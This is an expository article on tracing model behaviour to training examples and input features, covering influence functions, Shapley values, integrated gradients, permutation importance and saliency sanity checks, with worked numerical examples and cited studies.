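# Tracing a trained model's behaviour to the features and examples in its training data

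## What an importance score for training data measures

Data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples in its training data. Researchers score each example for its effect on something the model does, such as mislabelling a picture. Feature importance, an older and related line of work, instead scores parts of the model's input, such as the words of a prompt or the regions of a picture. Critics found many of its results unreliable and hard to understand, according to *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in the documentation of the quanda software library, and data attribution is one of the directions researchers have turned to since. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) traces questions about privacy, debugging and the choice of data to the underlying question of how much a particular training example shapes what a model learns.

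### Training, features and queries

A model, for present purposes, is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Large language models have billions of them. A training example pairs an input x with the output y that the trainers want, and a loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between the model's output and y into a single number, which is small when the output is good. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all N examples as low as possible:

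L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The search uses the gradient of the loss. This is a list with one number per parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases a little and the others stay put. Stepping against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where η is a small positive step size. Training repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. Each example pushes the parameters in a direction that suits it, but every push lands on parameters that all the earlier pushes have already moved. The finished network holds no record of which example is responsible for which part of the result, and that is why attribution takes work.

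A feature is a measurable property of an input, such as a table column, a word, an image region or a concept represented inside the model. Two features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, as "not" and "good" do in a film review. Training examples interact too. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one may have no effect on the model even though deleting both has a large effect.

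Scoring training data starts with expressing the behaviour to be explained as a number, called the query. The query might be the log-probability of one label for an image classifier, or of one answer for a language model.

Some models are agents, which repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose an action. The rule an agent uses to choose is its policy, which here is a trained network. A rollout is a record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions, its observations and its reward, a number that grades how well the attempt went. In reinforcement learning, an agent trains on its own rollouts, so what it learns early on changes the data it trains on later. The classifier in the next example has no such feedback loop, because its photographs were collected before training began.

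### Three questions about one mistake

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pastures, and most of the camel photographs show deserts. The network then fails on clear pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reduced its training loss by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. This fault is common in real models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembled 124 such misleading patterns from realistic questions about images, tested 15 large models that take both images and text, and found that even the best of them frequently relied on these patterns.

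Suppose, then, that the classifier has called a cow in a desert a camel, and somebody asks why. The "why" covers three questions:

- Which part of this photograph mattered? (feature importance)
- Which training photographs taught the network to answer "camel" here? (data attribution)
- Which part of those training photographs did the teaching? (training-feature attribution)

Even if we know that the network relied on the sand in the test photograph, we still don't know where it learned to link sand with camels. It may have learned this from the camel photographs, an earlier training dataset, or a batch of mislabelled pictures. A list of influential camel photographs, in turn, doesn't show which feature the network learned from them. Each photograph contains an animal, a background and perhaps a photographer's watermark, and the list is the same whichever of these the network picked up.

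Even a good map of the test image sometimes points away from the cause of a model's behaviour. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to separate sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep. The network learned to identify sheep by the square, and it frequently labelled sheep without one as cows. When the researchers ran a standard feature-importance method on one of these mistakes, it highlighted mainly the sheep. It could not highlight the square, which was missing from the test image. A data attribution score brought up training images of sheep with the square, and a map computed on those images highlighted the square. Bacha and George knew the right answer in advance because they had planted the square, but someone with a naturally collected dataset would not.

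The same paper has a case small enough to solve by hand. The true rule adds two numbers, y = x₁ + x₂. In every training example but one x₂ is zero, so the only information about x₂ sits in the odd one out, the input (0, c) with label c. The model is a linear one, fitted by ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty of strength λ that pulls the weights towards zero. Its weight on x₂ comes out as c²/(c² + λ). With c = 2 and λ = 1 the weight is 0.8, and for the new input (0, 5) the model predicts 4. (The correct answer is 5; the penalty accounts for the shortfall.)

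- Feature importance: the whole prediction comes from the second number of the new input. Where the 0.8 came from remains unexplained.
- Data attribution: delete the odd example and fit again, and the prediction drops from 4 to 0. Delete any other example and it stays at 4. The odd example gets all the credit.
- Training-feature attribution: keep the odd example but set its x₂ to zero, and the prediction again drops to 0. The credit belongs to that one number.

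In a network trained on a million photographs, the credit will spread over many examples and many parts of each, but the questions are the same.

### The "what if" behind a score

Each of these answers came from changing something and looking at the result. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare the methods for inputs with those for training data and find that both use the same few techniques, above all perturbation, which means altering or removing a piece to see what happens.

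Measuring feature importance takes little computation because the network's parameters don't change. We cover the sand with a grey square, run the trained network again and see how far the camel score falls. For data attribution, we remove a photograph from the training set, train the network again and compare its output on the query before and after. The difference is the removal effect. For training-feature attribution, we keep the photograph but paint grass over its sand, then train again. The last two methods require a full training run for every example or edit tested, which is rarely practical for a large model. Most scores in use are therefore estimates, often built from gradients. Influence functions, which a later section derives, estimate the removal effect without retraining. A gradient measures sensitivity to a very small change, so we need to check whether it also predicts the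 effect of a large one, such as complete removal.

Removing features or examples one at a time misses interactions between them, as Zhang and colleagues note. If a dataset contains ten thousand photographs of camels in the desert, removing one will hardly change the model. Each photograph might therefore score close to zero, even though together they explain the model's behaviour.

### Similarity is not cause

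A computer can rank training examples by their similarity to a model's output, much as a person can often guess which training pictures inspired a generated one. These rankings are often called data attribution, but they don't estimate how the output would change if an example were removed from the training data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) lists similarity, causal influence and mere use of the data as separate criteria, and cautions that similarity does not show that the model relied on an example.

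Word-for-word matching is the most persuasive kind of likeness. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool, *OLMoTrace*, that finds exact matches for pieces of a language model's response in the model's full training data. It searches some 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in about four and a half seconds. They state that users should not assume a match caused the output.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them word for word. Many of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and some followed a simple pattern such as counting. When the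 team also deleted text that overlapped only in part, the figure fell to about 1%. The exact copy was therefore unnecessary for those 40%, although any search would have ranked it first, and many of the completions depended on related text.

Searching for training examples by similarity can also miss those that change a model most. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took 5,415 facts and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those responsible, once by keyword and once with a gradient-based influence score. Keyword search was much better at finding sentences that state the fact. The researchers then gave a language model with 8 billion parameters one more training step on each retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The average change was +0.41% for sentences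 from the keyword search, +0.52% for sentences known to state the fact, and +0.90% for sentences from the influence score.

Some high-scoring examples from their wider search of the model's training data look odd at first. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was the biography of a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing from an association between names and nationalities. Their test uses one extra training step to measure what a sentence adds to a model that has already finished training, so a sentence whose content the model learned long ago may add little. They also found that influential examples and fact-stating examples overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer.

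A simpler objection applies to scores computed without using the model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents such a score for image generators and acknowledges that it is the same for every model trained on the same images. If two networks share training data but only one labels the desert cow a camel, such a score cannot explain the difference. Measuring similarity inside the model's own representations avoids this problem, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which does this, explicitly makes no claim about training influence. Similarity is a reasonable way to shortlist examples for removal tests.

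### Four choices to make before computing anything

Defining an attribution requires choosing the query, the unit that receives credit, the counterfactual, and whether to explain one particular model or the training procedure in general. Rege separates the first three and observes that none of them determines the others and that a method is not fully specified until all three are fixed. Two scores may disagree because they measure different things.

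*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the loss on one test example or on a whole test set among common queries. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows the query to be any number that the model's weights determine, as long as it has a gradient with respect to them. The choice of query affects which training examples score highest. If the query is the network's raw score for "camel", photographs of camels will probably dominate. If it is the gap between the scores for "camel" and "cow", photographs of cows in pastures also matter, because they taught the network to associate cows with grass. A query summed over a hundred photographs of cows in deserts measures a consistent tendency of the network, whereas a query on a single photograph may measure a one-off response.

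Most of the literature scores single examples. Deng and colleagues also find work that scores smaller units, such as tokens and concepts within an example, and larger ones, such as groups of examples and whole sources. One can also score a stage of training, to find out whether a behaviour came from the first broad training or from later training on a narrower dataset. Larger units are often the ones a developer can act on, since reviewing a million photographs one by one is impractical. But researchers often score a group by adding up its members' scores, which gives the wrong total when the examples interact.

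Removing an example is only one of the changes whose effect an importance score can measure. An investigator might instead halve the example's weight, correct its label, or edit one of its features, and a mislabelled photograph can easily matter a lot under one of these changes and little under another. When an agent gathers its own data, the investigator must also decide whether to keep its later experience as recorded (replay) or have the changed agent collect it anew (recollection).

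The remaining choice depends partly on what the investigator can access. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes investigators who can rerun the training, those who have only copies of the parameters saved during training, and those who have only the final model, such as a network downloaded from a public website. Rerunning the training with and without an example measures what the example contributes through the training procedure. Investigators with only the final model cannot do this, so Wei and colleagues propose measuring how sensitive that model is to the example. They train the model a little further, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the two results.

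Retraining is the more direct experiment on causes, but it produces new networks, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the same dataset can yield different ones. Retraining suits a developer who is choosing data for the next training run and cares about what the procedure tends to produce. Someone who must explain why a deployed classifier called a particular cow a camel has to infer the answer from how retrained models behave, or settle for measuring the sensitivity of the deployed model itself.

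## Measuring which features and interactions a model relies on

Most feature-importance methods, including those for agent policies, test a trained model by changing its input. They differ in what they replace a feature with, and this choice accounts for much of the compute they use and most of their errors.

### Shuffling a column or leaving it out

A lender has trained a model on past loans to predict whether an applicant will default. To measure how much the model's accuracy depends on income, the lender can shuffle the income column in a table of loans with known outcomes and run the model on the shuffled table. Shuffling keeps the same set of incomes but reassigns them at random among the applicants. The resulting rise in the model's average loss is the permutation importance of income. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced this score in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions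 of many decision trees, but it works with any predictive model.

One shuffle may happen to do more damage than another. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore pair each income with the remaining columns of every other row and average the losses. They report a ratio:

reliance on a feature = (average loss with the feature swapped between rows) / (average loss on the original rows)

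A ratio of 2 means that swapping incomes doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on income. The procedure needs no training, has no settings to tune, and gives statistically stable results because it averages over many rows. Hooker and Mentch (2019) acknowledge these advantages in *Please Stop Permuting Features* but argue that people should stop using the procedure, for reasons given below.

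Dropping a feature and retraining takes more computation, because each feature needs its own training run. The lender deletes the income column, trains a second model without it and compares the two losses. The main advantage is that neither model has to make predictions on scrambled rows. But as Fisher and colleagues point out, the comparison doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. If postcode predicts income well, the second model can use postcode instead, and the loss will barely rise even though the first model used income heavily. The method suits a lender who is deciding whether to collect incomes, but it is a poor guide to why the existing model turned somebody down.

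### Dividing one prediction among its features

Both scores so far describe accuracy over a whole table. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted in her own case, and here removing features one at a time runs into trouble. Take a model with two inputs,

f = 2a + b + 3ab

and explain its output at a = b = 1, which is 6, against a baseline of a = b = 0, where the output is 0. (A baseline is the reference input that stands for "feature absent".) Setting a to zero lowers the output from 6 to 1, an effect of 5. Setting b to zero lowers it to 2, an effect of 4. The two effects add up to 9, because the term 3ab disappears both times.

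Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid the double counting by averaging over the orders in which the features could arrive. If a arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 2. If it arrives second, it raises the output from 1 to 6. The average of 2 and 5 is 3.5. For b the two steps are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, and 3.5 + 2.5 = 6. With n features in a set F, the formula is

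φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. (The same formula can score training examples, with examples in place of features.)

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this formula. They justify it by proving that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the scores and the baseline output must add up to the prediction. Second, an absent feature must score zero. The third condition, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score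 must not fall.

v(S) is hard to define because a trained model needs a value in every column. An older approach trains a separate model for each subset of features, which means more than a million models for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee use a single model and define v(S) as its average output given the known values of the features in S. These conditional averages are hard to estimate, so the software often fills the missing columns with values from other rows, as if the features were independent.

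Even then there are too many subsets to evaluate, so Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, states that Kernel SHAP satisfies the Shapley properties only in the limit of infinitely many samples. With a finite sample, random variation can violate consistency. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, satisfies the properties exactly.

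### Following the gradient

A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which have too many orderings to average over. Taking the gradient with respect to the input gives a score for every pixel at once. Training uses the same operation, but with respect to the parameters. People usually display the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the high-scoring pixels are bright.

Plain gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

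IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

In practice, one divides the straight line between the two inputs into small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature's value. This takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the worked example, the gradient with respect to a is 2 + 3b, and b runs from 0 to 1 along the line, so the average is 3.5. The same reasoning gives b a score of 2.5.

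Integrated gradients match the Shapley values in this example, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues also consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁ because it is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input, whereas Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

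Sundararajan and colleagues also gave a uniqueness proof for integrated gradients, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to it. The paper supplies four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. So each of the two methods is unique under suitable conditions, yet they still give different scores for a minimum of two numbers. A uniqueness proof helps an investigator who has a reason to want its conditions, but it can't show that the scores answer her question.

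### Interactions that single scores hide

The models f = 2a + b + 3ab and g = 3.5a + 2.5b both output 6 at a = b = 1, and both have Shapley values of 3.5 for a and 2.5 for b. Setting b to zero lowers the output of f to 2 but that of g only to 3.5. The Shapley values don't distinguish the models because they split the interaction term 3ab in f evenly between the two features.

To recover the interaction, compare the joint effect with the separate ones:

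v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅) = 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3

For g the same calculation gives zero. When there are other features, the interaction of a and b may depend on which of them are present, and the Shapley interaction index averages over the possibilities:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i, j} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

With two features, the sum has one term, with weight 1, so the index is 3. A table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs of features, each with its own sum over subsets, and measuring an interaction among three features requires another index.

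Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures how much an interaction matters over a whole dataset. It starts from partial dependence: set a feature to some value in every row, run the model and average the predictions. Do this for a alone, for b alone and for the pair, and shift each result so that its mean is zero. Without an interaction, the joint effect PD_ab equals PD_a + PD_b in every row. The statistic measures the discrepancy:

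H² = Σ (PD_ab − PD_a − PD_b)² / Σ PD_ab²

If a and b are independent in the data and each is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, H² for the worked example is 2.25/20.75, so the interaction accounts for about 11% of the variation in the joint effect. If b were 1 in every row, H² would be zero, because the model is a straight line in a over those rows. The interaction index at a = b = 1 with a zero baseline would still be 3. A model with a low H-statistic can therefore still have an interaction that affects its output on new kinds of input.

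Pairs may also be too small a unit. A network that recognises cows depends on large groups of pixels that go together, not on any single pixel. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, but scores for groups can. To use group scores, the investigator has to find the right groups.

### Two columns with the same contents

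Correlated features cause the most trouble, and duplicate columns are the extreme case. Suppose a table contains the same column twice, as x₁ and x₂, with a variance of 1, and the outcome is exactly three times the column's value. Three models fit perfectly: one uses only x₁, one uses only x₂, and one uses half of each. They make the same prediction for every row in the table. The scores below are for squared loss. The SHAP scores are for a row one unit above the average, and they fill in missing columns as if the columns were independent.

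| Model | Permutation importance of x₁, x₂ | SHAP scores of x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | 18, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 3x₂ | 0, 18 | 0, 3 |
| 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

These scores correctly describe three different models, not the data, which are the same throughout. Dropping either column and retraining gives that column a score of zero, whichever model we start from, because the retrained model uses the other column instead. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from these zeros that neither column matters.

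SHAP as originally defined, with true conditional averages, gives all three models the scores 1.5 and 1.5, because knowing x₁ fixes x₂. A column that the first model ignores therefore gets half the credit. These scores reflect correlations in the data, so they are unsuitable for finding out which column a particular model uses.

In real tables, columns are only nearly interchangeable, and the random seed used in training can determine which one a model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model with two correlated columns, income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the others. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that no ranking can accurately reflect each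 model, stay the same under retraining and put every feature in order, because if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a fixed ranking must be wrong about one of the models. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. A computer has checked the proof but not the survey of datasets, which needs replication.

Caraker and colleagues don't blame SHAP, which they say computes the right values for each model. They recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it can't show which column a single model used to reject an applicant.

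Fisher and colleagues instead report the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models in a chosen class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. For x₁ above, the range runs from no reliance to complete reliance. Every good model relies heavily on the feature if the lowest value is high, and none does if the highest value is low. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. The conclusion assumes that some model in their chosen class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. They left computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

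### Impossible inputs and arbitrary baselines

Shuffling one of two correlated columns also creates rows that could not exist. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a table has columns for sex and pregnancy, and shuffling one of them produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how that type of model extrapolates.

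They measured how correlated features distort permutation importance, using a simulation in which they knew the true weights. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and frequently above a feature with a larger weight. Linear models trained on the same data kept the correct order. A linear model extrapolates linearly into regions without training data, which was correct in this simulation, whereas a forest combines predictions from distant rows.

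Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that SHAP has the same fault when the software fills missing columns independently. One of their repairs is to predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They first convert the values to a normal scale so that no shuffled value can leave the observed range. If the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula, the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones. The repaired score covers only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others, so two identical columns would both score zero, much as they do under retraining.

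In gradient methods, the baseline serves the same purpose as the shuffled column. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as an all-black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so every black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, and a saliency map for a picture of a black cow would leave out the cow. In the worked example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the scores from 3.5 and 2.5 to 5 and 0. Both pairs are correct, because they compare the same input with different baselines. A feature score is therefore hard to interpret if it is published without its baseline.

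### Maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a plausible saliency map, such as one that highlights the cow in a photo, is weak evidence of what a model relies on. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps at each stage until nothing the networks had learned was left. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did those of Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any network or training data.

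In a second test, more directly about training data, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. If a map still looks the same, it cannot depend on what a network learns from the true labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Integrated gradients gave mixed results in both tests. In the first, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks, but the ranking of pixels by signed score almost immediately stopped correlating with the original ranking.

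Some defenders of the methods think the test is flawed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that pure noise does extremely well on it, because two unrelated noise maps don't resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their good results. Binder and colleagues also argue that maps of the trained and randomised networks should be somewhat similar. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should give the lake low scores whether the later layers are trained or random. In their own test, they blurred patches of the image and checked whether the output changed most where the map had the highest scores. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. Citing earlier replies, they add that integrated gradients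 pass the randomisation test if the scores keep their signs, and that the same method can pass on one task and fail on another.

Binder and colleagues' point about noise rules out using the test to rank methods, since a useless map can pass. Their point about early layers is weaker because it doesn't apply once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation's maps unchanged even then. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that a good method should respond to the learned parameters.

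### What a score implies about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, one cannot infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score near zero that the feature makes no difference. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

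Suppose a lender's approval score depends only on income. It is 0 at zero income, rises to 10 at $60,000, and then falls, passing through 8 at $80,000. Against a baseline of zero income, completeness requires income's attribution to be +8 for an applicant who earns $80,000, although a pay rise would lower her approval score. Her attribution would also be +8 under a model whose approval score rises steadily from 0 and passes through 8 at the same income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any two kinds of behaviour near an input, provided the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks are. Without further assumptions, therefore, nobody can guarantee that a conclusion about this behaviour drawn from the attribution alone is more accurate than random guessing.

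A guarantee covers the worst case, which may be rare, so they also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responds to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which look only at the neighbourhood of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

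Despite the theorem, Shapley values still divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline as Lundberg and Lee's conditions require. For linear models, they also correctly predict how the model behaves on nearby inputs. The mistake is to use that division to predict the effect of changing an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

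The direct way to learn what changing an input would do is to change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

### From a dependence to its source

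Suppose an investigator edits the watermark on a set of chest X-rays, and the predicted probability of disease changes each time. She now knows that the classifier relies on the watermark, but she still has to find out which training examples led it to do so.

Some of a model's dependence on a feature may not come from the training data. In the example with two identical columns, all three models learned from the data to use the repeated value, but the choice between x₁ and x₂ came from something else, such as the random starting weights, so no training example explains it. A score of zero also doesn't show that the data lacked a pattern. In the model 3x₂, x₁ scores zero even though it predicts the outcome perfectly.

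What the investigator does have is a well-defined query for data attribution: the change in predicted probability when someone removes the watermark.

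## Estimating the effect of individual training examples

If the investigator with the chest X-rays has 100,000 training images, directly measuring the effect of removing each one takes at least 100,000 training runs. Separating those effects from random variation between seeds takes several times as many. Most data attribution methods are designed to avoid this much retraining.

### From retraining to a formula

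The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 to measure how strongly one observation affects a statistical estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They change an example's weight in the training loss by a tiny amount instead of deleting the example, because calculus gives the effect of a tiny change without retraining.

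Let L(θ) be the average loss over N examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. If we give one example z a small extra weight ε, the new parameters θ̂(ε) minimise L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ), where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.
2. Write Δ for the shift from θ̂ to θ̂(ε). Over a small shift, the gradient of L changes by about HΔ, where H is the curvature matrix of L at θ̂. So ∇L(θ̂) + HΔ + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) ≈ 0. (This leaves out a term that multiplies ε by Δ, since both are small.)
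3. ∇L(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ minimises L. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂).
4. The example has weight 1/N in the average, so deleting it means setting ε = −1/N. The shift becomes Δ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂).
5. The query q changes by its own gradient times the shift:

removal effect ≈ (1/N) · ∇q(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The curvature matrix H, also called the Hessian, has one row and one column per parameter. The entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the gradient for parameter j changes as parameter k increases.

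The rightmost term in the formula, ∇ℓ, measures how strongly the example still pushes on the trained parameters. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, which is why outliers and mislabelled examples often score high. H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the parameters. The change is small in directions where many other examples constrain the parameters, because the curvature there is high. Multiplying by ∇q then keeps only the part of the change that affects the query.

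The curvature matrix can reverse the sign of a score. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored each training image by its effect on the model's prediction for one test image of a 7. When they left out the curvature matrix, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s that were, to the model, so different from the test image that training on them made it less likely to classify that image as a 7.

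Koh and Liang also tested the method on a fault they had planted. From a dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients, they deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on this dataset made wrong predictions for many children. The cause was not clear from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, each of the four children in the training data scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patient.

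### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, and that the loss there is smooth and curves upwards in every direction, since otherwise H may have no inverse. It also treats deleting an example as a tiny change in its weight. Ridge and logistic regression meet every condition except the last. Neural networks rarely meet any of them, because developers stop training early, the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions, and common activation functions have kinks.

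A kink in the loss can make estimates of an example's effect inaccurate, because the second derivative doesn't reflect how close the example is to the kink. Koh and Liang's first estimates for a support vector machine, whose loss has a kink, were considerably too large. They fixed this by computing the estimates with a smoothed version of the loss.

The usual remedy for flat and downward directions is damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of H. This amounts to penalising movement away from the trained parameters, so it changes what the formula estimates. According to work by Bae and colleagues, summarised in class notes by Rohit and Laird (2024), *Importance of training data points*, the formula for a network estimates the effect of removing an example from the trained network while keeping its outputs on the other examples close to what they were. This differs from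 the effect of training from scratch without the example. Wei and colleagues derive a similar formula from their further-training experiment without assuming that training has finished. Their formula contains an extra term that is zero when the gradient of the training loss is zero.

### Three rows by hand

A regression with two weights is small enough to check the formula against real retraining. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no intercept, and training minimises half the squared errors plus half the squared weights:

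Σ ½(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + ½(w₁² + w₂²)

The training data are three rows: input (1, 0) with target 1, input (2, 0) with target 2, and input (0, 1) with target 1. Only the first two rows affect w₁ and only the third affects w₂. Setting the gradient to zero gives 6w₁ = 5 and 2w₂ = 1, so the weights are 5/6 and 1/2. The query is the prediction at (2, 2), which is 5/3 + 1 = 8/3.

To find the removal effect of row 3, delete it and train again. Nothing then supports w₂ against the penalty, so w₂ falls to zero and the prediction falls by 1. The influence function gets there, or tries to, without retraining:

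- The row's error is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so its gradient is (0, −1/2).
- The curvature matrix has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing by the curvature gives a shift in the weights of (0, −1/4).
- The gradient of the query is (2, 2), so the estimated change in the prediction is 2 × (−1/4) = −0.5.

(The objective here is a sum and not an average, so the factor 1/N drops out.) The estimate is half the true effect. The same steps for the other rows give this table:

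| Row | Fall in the prediction after retraining | Influence function's estimate | Leverage | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 0), target 1 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2: (2, 0), target 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 3: (0, 1), target 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The estimates rank the rows correctly but are all too small, because the formula uses the curvature with the row still included. Row 2 supplies 4 of the 6 units of curvature for w₁. Removing it leaves 2, so the same push moves the weight three times as far.

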